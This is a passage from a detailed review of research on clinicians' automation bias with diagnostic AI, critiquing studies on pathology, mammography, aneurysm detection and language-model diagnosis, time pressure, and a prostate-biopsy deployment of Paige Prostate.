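### Were the mistakes larger under pressure?

The most worrying result is that wrong decisions seemed to be worse under the countdown. In negative consultations, the final estimate was on average 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, although they report no significance test for these figures because the sample was so small.

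Each average comes from only 19 cases, and the standard deviations were large, at 20.7 points with the countdown and 17.4 without. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(20.7² ÷ 19 + 17.4² ÷ 19), or about 6.2 points. The observed difference of 8.4 points is roughly 1.35 standard errors, less than the two or so that researchers usually look for. A 95% interval would run from about 4 points smaller under pressure to 21 points larger.

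Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 38 cases were independent. Some presumably involved the same pathologist, or the same image with the same wrong advice. One badly misread image that happened to appear more often among the timed cases could produce much of the gap. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment, but only weak evidence that time pressure makes the mistakes bigger.

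### Would some answers have changed anyway?

The experiment's main weakness is that no group repeated the task without AI. People often give different answers when they see the same image twice, so a participant who estimated 24% in the first round and 27% in the second may have been following the AI or may have changed the estimate just from seeing the image again.

Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues (2026), in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, measured this kind of inconsistency on a related task. Pathologists estimated the share of lung tumour cells carrying PD-L1, a protein doctors use to choose treatment, and unknowingly rescored some of the same cases the next day. Of 4,441 repeated readings, 8.6% crossed the 50% cut-off and 4.1% crossed the 1% cut-off. The pathologists received no AI advice between the two readings.

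If the Ingolstadt participants had been as inconsistent as the pathologists were at the 50% cut-off, about 48 of their 560 second estimates would have crossed the threshold without any influence from the AI. These would look like negative consultations only if the participant moved from right to wrong on an image that the AI also got wrong. If half of the 48 went from right to wrong, and the AI was wrong in half of those, ordinary inconsistency would account for 12 of the 38 negative consultations.

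This is a rough guess. Bänfer and colleagues chose many cases near the cut-offs, which makes changes more likely. But their pathologists had just had the same training and waited one day between readings instead of two weeks, which probably makes changes less likely. The 29 apparent corrections need the same discount, because a second look alone can also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

The same problem affects the evidence for anchoring. Over the whole experiment, the regression weights were 0.55 for participants' first estimates and 0.44 for the AI's figure. But the AI's figure would get some weight even for a participant who never looked at it, because her second estimate and the AI's figure would both tend to be high on images with many tumour cells.

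Rosbach and colleagues also split the estimates by the quality of the advice. When the AI was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, its weight was 0.74. When it was further away, its weight was 0.30, which they take as a sign that participants could not fully disregard poor advice. They may be right, but some of this pattern would appear without any advice, because a new unaided estimate would also tend to land nearer to the AI's figure when that figure is good. The AI probably influenced the participants, but the experiment can't show how much.

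The unaided round also always came first. By the second round, participants had already used the software and estimated 20 percentages, so practice may explain part of the improvement that the team attributes to the AI. Giving half of the participants the AI in the first round would have helped separate the effect of practice from that of the AI. Including a group that worked without the AI in both rounds would have let the team measure directly how much participants' estimates ordinarily vary.

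### Is it a mistake to rely more on the AI when rushed?

Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (p = 0.017). This is the best-supported effect of time pressure in the experiment, but it may be partly an artefact. Hurried estimates tend to be more erratic, and the reliance measure counts any change from the first estimate, in either direction. Participants assessed the same images under the countdown in both rounds, so haste could have made both estimates less stable and raised measured reliance even if the AI's influence stayed the same.

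If the rise is real, it may still have been sensible. When two estimates are independent and equally accurate, their average is more accurate than either one, so a weight of 0.5 on good advice is not in itself a bias. People often give advice less weight than it deserves, typically about 0.3. When one source is less accurate than the other, it should count for less:

best weight on advice = (own error)² ÷ ((own error)² + (AI's error)²)

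If the AI's typical error were 13.6 points, the same as an unhurried pathologist's, the best weight on its advice would be 0.50 without the countdown. With the countdown, the pathologist's own error rose to 15.3 points, which raises the best weight to 0.56. This increase of 0.06 equals the increase in reliance. The match is partly luck, and the formula assumes that the pathologist and the AI make unrelated mistakes. Still, a careful person who knew that haste had made her less accurate would have behaved much as the participants did.

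Patients are better off if pathologists rely on the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong. A rushed pathologist who moves every estimate towards the AI's figure by the same amount becomes more accurate when the advice is good and less accurate when it is bad. Under the countdown, the participants' average error was still lower with AI than without it, so the gains outweighed the losses on this set of images. A set with more images of the kinds of tissue on which the model performed poorly could have reversed the result.

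### Experience and confidence

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues divided participants into four experience groups, from less than 5 years to more than 15, and estimated that reliance fell by 0.06 from each group to the next, a gap of 0.18 between the least and the most experienced. Only two participants had less than 5 years' experience and three had 10 to 15, so the estimate comes mostly from comparing the 15 most experienced people with the eight who had 5 to 10 years.

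Less reliance on the AI is not always better, because experienced pathologists may reject correct advice as well as wrong advice, as the team acknowledges. They may also give more consistent answers from one round to the next, which would lower their reliance score regardless of what they thought of the AI.

Participants also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Each extra point of confidence when working alone was associated with 0.03 less reliance on the AI afterwards, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Each extra point in the assisted round was associated with 0.08 more reliance. The team suggests that people follow the AI more closely when they feel reassured by it. But agreeing with the AI could equally have made participants more confident, since they gave the rating after their answer. Average confidence rose from 3.30 alone to 3.64 with the AI, and the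 countdown barely changed it.

### When the AI repeats the pathologist's mistake

The 38 negative consultations include only cases where the AI overturned a pathologist's correct answer. They therefore exclude false confirmation, in which the pathologist is already wrong and the AI makes a similar error. Suppose the true percentage is 12%, the pathologist estimates 26% and the AI estimates 30%. The pathologist finishes at 28%, above the threshold and reassured.

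Rosbach and colleagues looked for false confirmation in 216 assisted estimates that were more than five points from the truth. In all of them, the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate erred in the same direction. For every 10 extra points between a participant's first estimate and the AI's figure, the final estimate was on average 6.5 points further from the AI's figure without the countdown and 5.6 points further with it. The team concluded that time pressure weakened false confirmation, which they had expected it to strengthen.

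This conclusion doesn't follow from the slopes. Subtracting the advice from both sides of the weighted-average formula gives:

final − advice = (1 − weight) × (first − advice)

If a person gives all advice the same weight, whether or not it resembles her own view, the slope equals one minus that weight. Slopes of 0.65 and 0.56 correspond to weights of 0.35 and 0.44. The apparent weakening of false confirmation under the countdown is therefore the same increase in reliance, measured on a smaller set of estimates.

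The team recognised that a fixed weight could produce the slope, so they ran another analysis comparing two groups of estimates. In 78, the AI shared the error in the participant's first estimate and was within 15 points of it. In the other 139, the AI was further away. Participants gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.60 when it was close and 0.43 when it was further away. This comparison tests for false confirmation, but the team did not run it separately with and without the countdown, so the experiment provides little evidence about how haste affects false confirmation.

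The comparison is also imprecise. The standard errors of the two weights were 0.17 and 0.06, so the difference of 0.17 is about one standard error. Both groups include only estimates that were still wrong at the end, so they exclude any pathologist who noticed the shared mistake and corrected it.

Confidence differed more clearly. It was 3.87 out of 5 when the AI's estimate was close to the participant's mistaken one and 3.24 when it was not. That difference could matter more in practice than a small change in the estimate, because a pathologist who feels sure has less reason to ask a colleague or contact the molecular laboratory.

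### A countdown is not a queue

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown does not reproduce the pressure of a queue. A pathologist with 40 cases to finish can spend five seconds on an obvious one and several minutes on one where the AI's figure looks odd. The countdown allowed ten seconds for every image, which may have exaggerated how much pathologists relied on the AI for difficult images.

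A long queue could also make over-reliance worse. The participants judged only ten timed images per round, so they did not work a long shift or learn over months that checking the AI rarely changes the answer.

Unlike in normal work, participants also had no clinical information about the patient and could not look at other slides, and they may have taken less care than with a real diagnosis. The example cells beside each prediction may also have increased their trust in the AI. Some of these differences would raise the rate of negative consultations and others would lower it, so the 7% rate is a poor forecast for a working laboratory.

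## Do other clinicians follow wrong AI advice, and does hurry make it worse?

The Ingolstadt experiment tested 28 people on one task. To find out whether other clinicians also follow wrong advice, researchers often show them suggestions that supposedly come from an AI, some of which are deliberately wrong. Other teams take a real product and choose cases it got wrong. Participants in both kinds of experiment see far more wrong advice than they would in a hospital, so the results describe how clinicians behave when the AI is wrong, but not how often patients are harmed.

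### Mammograms with the wrong category

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a much-cited 2023 experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first 10, which served as training, and deliberately wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

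| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Estimated score on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the radiologists did equally well on all the mammograms with right suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion without looking at the mammograms would have scored 70%. The 22 less experienced radiologists scored lower because they rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and misread most of the mammograms with wrong ones.

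The fall from 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. The two percentages come from different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. The fall also includes the benefit of right suggestions. If an inexperienced radiologist would have scored 50% alone, the right suggestions added 30 points and the wrong ones removed 30. Dratsch and colleagues showed that the suggestions had a large influence, but nobody read mammograms without one, so the experiment can't separate the benefit from the harm.

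The figure was smaller in a more recent simulation, reported in *AI can mislead radiologists* on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope. Radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions about a third of the time: in 65 of 180 cases when the AI's answer came first, and in 61 of 180 when it came after their own reading.

### Cancers the software did not mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a real AI product, made by Lunit, and mistakes it had actually made. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. An eye tracker recorded their gaze both times. The team had picked the mammograms so that the software was wrong on 28 of them, with 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

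On the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI (10 cancers) and 39% with it (five or six).

Eye tracking showed that readers searched slightly less with AI. On these cancers they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) a second with AI and 0.47 without, or about one fewer in a 30-second reading. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the team thinks this reduced search led readers to miss the cancers. It may be part of the cause, but the reduction was small, while the share of cancers missed rose from 29% to 61%. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

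Focusing on what the software marks can also be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The same habit would presumably lead them to miss a cancer in an area the software had not marked.

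The readers in the NHS experiment seemed to cope better with false alarms. On the 14 healthy women whom the software had flagged, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. They may have been following the AI, although Hall concludes, roughly, that experienced readers can resist a wrong flag. The software displayed any area that it scored at 10 or more out of 100, and readers could see the score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's mammogram with prompts scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it when working alone, and two did so with the AI. The experiment counted those prompts as false alarms, but a reader could reasonably have taken such low scores as reassurance.

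Both results could also have arisen if readers recalled fewer women in the second round, for whatever reason, because they would then find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The AI round always came second and no group repeated the task without AI, which is the same gap as in the Ingolstadt experiment. Taib and colleagues present the work as a pilot. They used one company's software, included only six mammograms that the software had correctly cleared, and tested readers with little experience of working with AI.

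Taib and colleagues want software companies to reduce missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. Lowering the threshold for marking an area would do that, but it would also add marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, so the team warns against adding marks.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues, is a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations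 with deliberately inserted errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from graded it on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered AI recommendations and 73.3% with planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The participating physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with errors.

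These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. That figure still includes physicians who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

The trial had no group without AI, so the 73.3% could be what these physicians would have scored on their own. In that case, the planted errors would have removed the benefit of AI without making the physicians worse than unaided doctors. The trial shows that a 20-hour course did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but the course may still have reduced the effect, since there was no untrained group for comparison.

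In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 registered nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 short cases that came with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. The AI's advice was deliberately wrong in 11 of the cases. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and 84% of the right ones. The participants came from a paid online panel, which did not independently check their credentials for the study.

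They did this despite having more warning than a hospital user would get. After every case, the screen showed whether the advice had been right, and they gained or lost points accordingly. On average, they accepted half of the wrong advice, even though they rated it about 0.8 points less trustworthy on a seven-point scale before they saw the answer. Asking clinicians how much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for recording what they do with its advice.

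*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, included the experiments by Dratsch, Taib and Qazi and their colleagues. It concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right about their size, but the effect itself is hard to doubt, given how often several kinds of clinicians followed wrong advice on very different tasks.

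### Does experience protect?

More experienced participants relied less on the AI in the Ingolstadt experiment, and Dratsch and colleagues found the same tendency. When the supposed AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the team's measure of bias, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They still misread more than half of the mammograms that the supposed AI had labelled wrongly.

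The clearest evidence that experience matters comes from brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested nine radiologists in Munich on 20 scans, asking them to find aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. In ten of the scans, commercial software had flagged something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel. Every radiologist read every scan with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had the software for only one of two sets of scans, so practice could not make the AI look better, as it could in the Ingolstadt and NHS experiments.

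Three of the radiologists were trainees with a year or less of experience in brain imaging. Without the software, they were certain that no aneurysm was present at the falsely flagged spots in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they were certain in seven, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from nine to 21. The three most senior radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software. The contrast is large, but each group had only three people.

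The trainees also gained the most from the software. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though that fall could be due to chance. If a department withheld the software from trainees to protect them from false alarms, they would therefore miss aneurysms that the software helped them find.

Clinicians can also act on a wrong flag without believing it. Two of the Munich radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a flag, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. Experience may improve a radiologist's judgement without reducing these pressures.

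The Munich experiment could not test omission errors, because none of its 20 scans contained an aneurysm that the software had missed entirely. The NHS readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, did face cancers the software had missed, and they missed almost half of the cancers they had found alone. This difference makes sense, since even a senior radiologist has no flagged finding to check when the software misses something. Experience probably protects better against commission errors than against omission errors, though no single experiment here compared the two in junior and senior readers.

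Seniority is also a poor guide to who will benefit from AI. In an experiment with 140 radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks, years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would improve with AI help. Skill did not predict improvement across the 15 tasks as a whole either, when the analysts measured the two on separate cases. Measuring both on the same cases made weaker readers seem to improve more, mostly because a reader who does badly on a case by chance will usually do better on it next time. The size of the AI's errors mattered more than the reader's skill.

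### Clinicians also ignore good advice

A clinician who never looked at the AI would score perfectly on a test that counted only how often people followed planted errors, but would get no benefit from the system. A fair test also has to count under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomised 50 American physicians in family, internal or emergency medicine to work through up to six written cases in an hour, either with the usual reference sources or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only the usual sources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30 points).

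Those physicians could consult an AI that diagnosed better than they did, at least on written cases, but it barely helped them. They may have read good advice and rejected it, or their questions may have produced worse advice than the investigators got. The scores don't show which happened. In the Pakistani trial, the investigators supplied finished recommendations, and physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9%. The two trials tested different physicians, so the comparison is only suggestive, but doctors may use advice more readily when they don't have to work to get it.

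Image readers also reject correct advice. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists departed from about one in five correct suggestions. Choudhury and colleagues counted 16% of correct recommendations as rejected, or 13% excluding cases where participants ran out of time. They also describe a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice, but relied little on the AI overall and mostly trusted themselves.

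Specialists judging images in their own field have more reason to trust themselves than a nurse judging a short written case outside her usual work. Choudhury and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why their results differed from the dermatologists'. The same person can also rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others, as the mammography table shows. The less experienced radiologists would have done better by following every suggestion, and better still by following only the correct ones.

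### Two opposite predictions about hurry

Hurry could plausibly make clinicians rely on an AI's advice more or less. The more familiar prediction is that they rely on it more when their mental load is high. Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review of automation bias listed workload, complex tasks and time constraints among the conditions that encourage it, because they strain mental resources. Working memory holds about four items, which limits how many competing diagnoses a doctor can weigh at once, and an AI's suggestion gives the doctor a way to stop weighing them.

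Psychologists describe the mechanism as anchoring with too little adjustment. A person starts from the number or diagnosis she has seen, then moves away from it as she thinks of reasons to. Each step takes effort, and if time runs out early, she stops closer to where she began, so the advice has more influence on her answer. Rosbach and colleagues predicted and found a modest increase in this influence among their pathologists under time pressure.

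The opposite prediction is that hurried clinicians will ignore the advice, because reading it, comparing it with their own view and deciding what to do about any disagreement all take time. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) lists an American study in which a heavier mental workload lowered clinicians' trust in an AI system. That fits this prediction, but the nurses and physicians who accepted half of the wrong recommendations showed that lower trust does not always mean lower reliance.

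Relying on the aid may also be a sensible response to hurry, as the formula for the best weight on advice implied for the pathologists. *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), a human factors conference paper by Rice and colleagues, links dependence on automation under time pressure with better performance.

### Experiments that changed the time limit

The most detailed test, reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), recruited adult members of the public in the United States through a crowdsourcing website. Participants used a fictional alien's symptoms and a set of written rules to choose which of several medicines to prescribe. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best but acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

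Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle. Others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The second of two experiments had 316 participants, half of whom worked with timers on the screen. One timer counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle, but participants could take longer.

| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 66% | 51% |
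| Score, advice shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Score, advice shown after own answer | 79% | 76% |
| Agreed with flawed advice, advice shown first | 41% | 59% |
| Agreed with flawed advice, advice shown after own answer | 36% | 44% |
| Seconds per puzzle, advice shown first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per puzzle, advice shown after own answer | 79 | 55 |

Time pressure made people rely more on the AI, especially when they had not yet formed an opinion. When the advice came first, agreement with flawed recommendations rose by a statistically significant 18 points under the timer. When people answered for themselves first, it rose by eight points, which Swaroop and colleagues call marginal. Answering first took an extra 14 seconds per puzzle under the timer.

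The timer still lowered scores by only three points for people with AI advice, compared with 15 points for people without it, because most of the advice was good. Under the timer, over-reliance rose, but the AI also became more valuable. Both could happen in a hospital, and an investigator who measured only one would draw the wrong conclusion about whether to keep the software.

Two features of the experiment weaken the 18-point figure. First, "flawed" advice included second-best medicines, which still treated the alien and earned half marks, so agreeing with one is a much milder mistake than missing a cancer. Second, participants could choose the same second-best medicine without following the AI. Rushed people made more mistakes on their own, so accidental agreement with flawed advice probably rose under the timer too.

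An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no significant rise in agreement with flawed advice, which went from 51% to 56% when the advice came first. Each person worked both with and without the timer, and Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people kept up the fast pace after the timer disappeared. That would have narrowed the difference between the two conditions. If clinicians also keep hurrying after a busy period, a study comparing busy and quiet days in one department would underestimate the effect of pressure.

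Participants who often agreed with flawed advice in the first half of a session usually did so in the second half too. The half of participants who relied less on flawed advice scored better than either the AI alone or people without AI, while those who relied on it more generally did no better than the AI alone. Personality questionnaires hardly predicted which group a participant would be in.

Other experiments found that hurry has no effect on reliance, or reduces it. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues, who always asked people for their own answer before showing the advice, and shortened one stage of the task at a time. Reliance did not consistently rise when people had less time to study the problem, and it usually fell when they had less time to reconsider after seeing the advice.

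In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) ran two laboratory experiments in which participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of luggage. Some worked unaided and others had an automated adviser. When the advice came before the inspection, the shorter time harmed performance with and without the adviser. When it came after the inspection but before the final decision, the shorter time harmed only unaided participants.

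Earlier research suggested that time pressure makes people rely more on an aid. Since people usually do worse with a good aid than the aid does alone, Rieger and Manzey had reason to expect that hurry would improve joint results by making people defer to the aid more. Neither of their experiments found this improvement. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, and they still relied on it too little even when they had only 4.5 seconds.

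Choudhury and colleagues studied two groups of clinicians. The group with 45 seconds per case accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations, and the group with no time limit accepted 49.5%. These similar rates are not evidence that hurry is harmless, because the groups judged different cases and 74% of the timed group had more than ten years' experience, compared with 38% of the untimed group. Choudhury and colleagues do not attribute any difference between the groups to the time limit. The timed group's rate also depends on how to treat cases where the page moved on before the participant had answered. Choudhury and colleagues counted these as rejections, and leaving them out raises the rate to 54%.

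### The cost of checking

Most of these results make sense if hurried people skip whichever step saves the most time. When the advice appears first, that step is working out their own answer, and people who skip it rely on the advice. When people have already answered, the step left to skip is reconsidering, so those with little time keep their own answer, as Cao and colleagues usually found. With the luggage images, the deadline applied to the inspection and the advice was quick to take in afterwards, so people could use it to make up for a poor inspection.

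On this view, the important factor is how long it takes to check the advice compared with accepting or ignoring it. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review of automation bias made the same idea central, calling it verification complexity. The explanation remains a hypothesis because it was devised after the results were known, and no experiment here varied both the time needed for checking and the time limit.

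Hurry has different implications for different kinds of diagnostic software. Radiologists can check a false flag on a scan fairly easily, because they only have to look at one spot and know what a harmless vessel loop looks like. Hurry might therefore not increase reliance on these flags much, at least among senior radiologists. Checking a tumour cell percentage properly means counting cells, which a pathologist can't do in ten seconds.

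Images that the software leaves unmarked are the most worrying case. Accepting the lack of a mark takes no time, while checking it means searching the whole mammogram or slide unaided. If the time needed determines whether readers check, hurry should increase omission errors more than any other kind. The NHS readers missed cancers this way, and Taib and colleagues report no deadline. It would be useful to know how many they would miss at the end of a long list.

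Hurry could make doctors either more or less likely to follow wrong advice in a language model's long answer. A doctor with a full waiting room may read only the first diagnosis and accept it, or may not open the answer at all. The trials in Pakistan and the United States allowed 10 to 12 minutes a case and gave both groups the same limit, so they provide no evidence on the effect of hurry.

Very little of this evidence comes from practising clinicians under time pressure, and none comes from a real workload. Swaroop and colleagues tested online volunteers. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, a later paper described as simulated medical search, Rieger and Manzey had participants look for target letters. Tatasciore and Loft used an uninhabited vehicle management task in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Of the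 experiments on hurry described here, only the pathology countdown and the 45-second limit used health professionals, 96 in all, and both created the pressure with an on-screen clock.

Hospitals that already use diagnostic AI could get better evidence from their own records. They could take cases where the software later proved wrong and compare how often clinicians had agreed with it on light and heavy shifts, much as Ivanovic and colleagues counted errors by shift volume. This would miss errors that nobody ever discovers, and busy shifts may bring harder cases, but it would measure clinicians with real patients and real workloads.

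## What happened when AI advisers were put into routine care?

Studies of routine care measure things such as how many reports change and how long patients wait, because researchers cannot plant wrong advice in real patients' records. In pathology, the fullest example is the Articulate Pro study. Over about two years from June 2022, 11 specialist pathologists in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol reported 1,613 prostate biopsy cases, 1,049 of them with the Paige Prostate software.

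Paige Prostate labels each slide as suspicious or not suspicious for cancer and marks the most suspicious spot with a crosshair. A second module measures the tumour and proposes a grade. Prostate cancers are graded from Grade Group 1 (least aggressive) to 5, which helps doctors choose between treatment and active surveillance (monitoring the cancer and treating it only if it progresses). Some biopsies contain a few glands that look suspicious but don't prove cancer, a finding called atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP). The study grouped ASAP with cancer when it measured the software's accuracy.

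### The four phases

Browning and colleagues introduced the software in phases at three hospitals, which they called A, B and C for anonymity. In the first phase, the pathologists reported 564 cases as usual to provide a baseline. In the second, they learned to use the software on 48 pilot cases.

The third phase was the full second read, in which pathologists locked their report before opening the AI's output. If the two disagreed about whether the case contained cancer, or about its highest grade, the pathologist had to resolve the disagreement with an extra stain or a colleague's opinion before authorising the report. The investigators called this adjudication. Disagreements between Grade Groups 4 and 5 were exempt because they rarely affect treatment. In the fourth phase, a concurrent read of 604 cases, pathologists could see the AI's output from the start.

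Hospital C gave up on the third phase after 11 cases. It had joined late, and the detailed data entry and compulsory adjudication took more time than its pathologists could spare. The investigators counted the 11 cases as an extended pilot and moved the hospital on to concurrent reading after 21 practice cases, without having measured how the AI affected its pathologists' diagnoses. Hospital C was the smallest of the three, with about 400 prostate biopsies a year, and the slowest. Its reports took an average of 303 hours at baseline, compared with 163 hours at hospital A and 134 at hospital B.

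### Twenty-one changed reports

Hospitals A and B completed the second read on 386 cases. The protocol required adjudication in 142 of them (37%), and pathologists chose it in another 16. In 21 cases (5.4%), the final report differed from the version the pathologist had locked. The grade changed in 19 of these, and a benign diagnosis became cancer or ASAP in the other two.

Local panels, which included a urologist or a cancer specialist, judged that five of the changes (1.3% of 386 cases) could have affected treatment. One man's grade fell, which made active surveillance an option, though he chose treatment. Another man's grade rose, and his doctors no longer offered surveillance. A third man's grade also rose, which made treatment more likely than watchful waiting. The fourth man's diagnosis changed from benign to Grade Group 1 cancer, and he went on active surveillance. The fifth man's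 changed from benign to ASAP, so his doctors would repeat the biopsy sooner if his blood test worsened. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%.

The AI's advice does not fully explain the 21 changes. The grade changed in 19 cases, and the final grade matched the AI's in only nine of them. In two of the others, the AI had proposed a higher grade than the pathologist's, but the final grade was lower than the pathologist's. These changes came from a colleague's second opinion, which the AI had prompted. Pathologists often disagree about grade, so a hospital that sent 37% of its cases to a colleague without any AI would presumably change some grades too. The study had no such comparison group and no independent expert panel. The colleague could also see both earlier opinions, so some of the changes may not have been corrections.

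Browning and colleagues estimate that using the AI across the UK could improve 3,000 to 5,000 of the 70,000 to 100,000 prostate biopsy reports that pathologists write each year. By the same arithmetic, about 900 to 1,300 of those changes might affect treatment. Improving 3,000 to 5,000 reports would also require some 26,000 to 37,000 adjudications a year, because the estimate relies on the 5.4% of reports changed in the study phase that made adjudication compulsory. Nobody knows how many reports the AI changes in a concurrent read, when pathologists see its output as they read the biopsy.

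### The pathologist who waited for the AI

One of the five important changes is weaker evidence of the AI's benefit than it appears. A pathologist at hospital B had noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering an immunohistochemistry stain to support that view. The pathologist expected the AI, whose output came next, to flag the area, and so locked the report as benign without ordering the stain. The software did flag the area, the pathologist ordered the stain, and the final report was Grade Group 1 cancer.

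The study counts this as a diagnosis changed by AI. But Browning and colleagues acknowledge that the pathologist would have ordered the stain even without the software. The man would then have received the same diagnosis, so the number of important changes due to the AI falls from five to four.

The case also shows a weakness in second reads. A locked report should record what the pathologist would conclude alone, but this pathologist had already left part of the decision to the software before seeing its output. The investigators suggest that some other pathologists looked harder than usual in this phase, so that the AI would not find something they had missed. Either habit makes the locked reports a poor record of normal unaided work.

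Relying on the AI to flag a suspicious area is risky when the area is small. In the second-read phase, the software did not flag two of 293 cancers and nine of 28 ASAP cases. If it had not flagged the tiny area at hospital B, the pathologist might have let the benign report stand.

### Fewer stains, and faster reports at one hospital

Browning and colleagues compared the baseline phase with the concurrent read to see how the AI affected the laboratory.

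| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with extra stains, baseline | 38.9% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| Cases with extra stains, concurrent read | 24.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| Mean turnaround, baseline (hours) | 163.4 | 134.4 | 302.7 |
| Mean turnaround, concurrent read (hours) | 130.6 | 140.1 | 274.3 |
| Adjusted change in turnaround (hours) | −30.1 | +6.4 | −28.9 |
| 95% confidence interval (hours) | −40.7 to −19.5 | −7.8 to +20.6 | −61.1 to +3.4 |

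Staining fell by a large and statistically significant amount at all three hospitals, even after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses. The pathologists hardly seem to have noticed. Of the eight who answered a survey at the end of the study, only one agreed that the AI might reduce requests for stains.

Browning and colleagues think that the AI made pathologists more certain, so they needed fewer stains. That is a clear gain if the extra stains were unnecessary, but a reassuring output could also persuade a pathologist to skip a stain that would have revealed a cancer. The share of cases diagnosed as cancer did not fall at any hospital, which makes a large number of missed cancers unlikely, but a handful among the 126 benign reports in the concurrent phase would not have shown up in that comparison. The surveyed pathologists ranked support for a benign diagnosis when the software flagged nothing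 as its most useful function, so mistakes would be easiest to overlook in those cases.

Turnaround time fell significantly only at hospital A, by 30.1 hours. About five of those hours came from the laboratory stage, before a pathologist received the case, where the AI could not have helped. Fewer stains probably explain part of the rest. If each stained case waited three extra days, the fall in the share of cases stained from 39% to 24% would shorten the average by about 11 hours. Quicker reading and hospital changes unrelated to the AI may also have contributed. Turnaround time counts all elapsed hours, including nights, so the reduction does not show how much working time the software saved pathologists.

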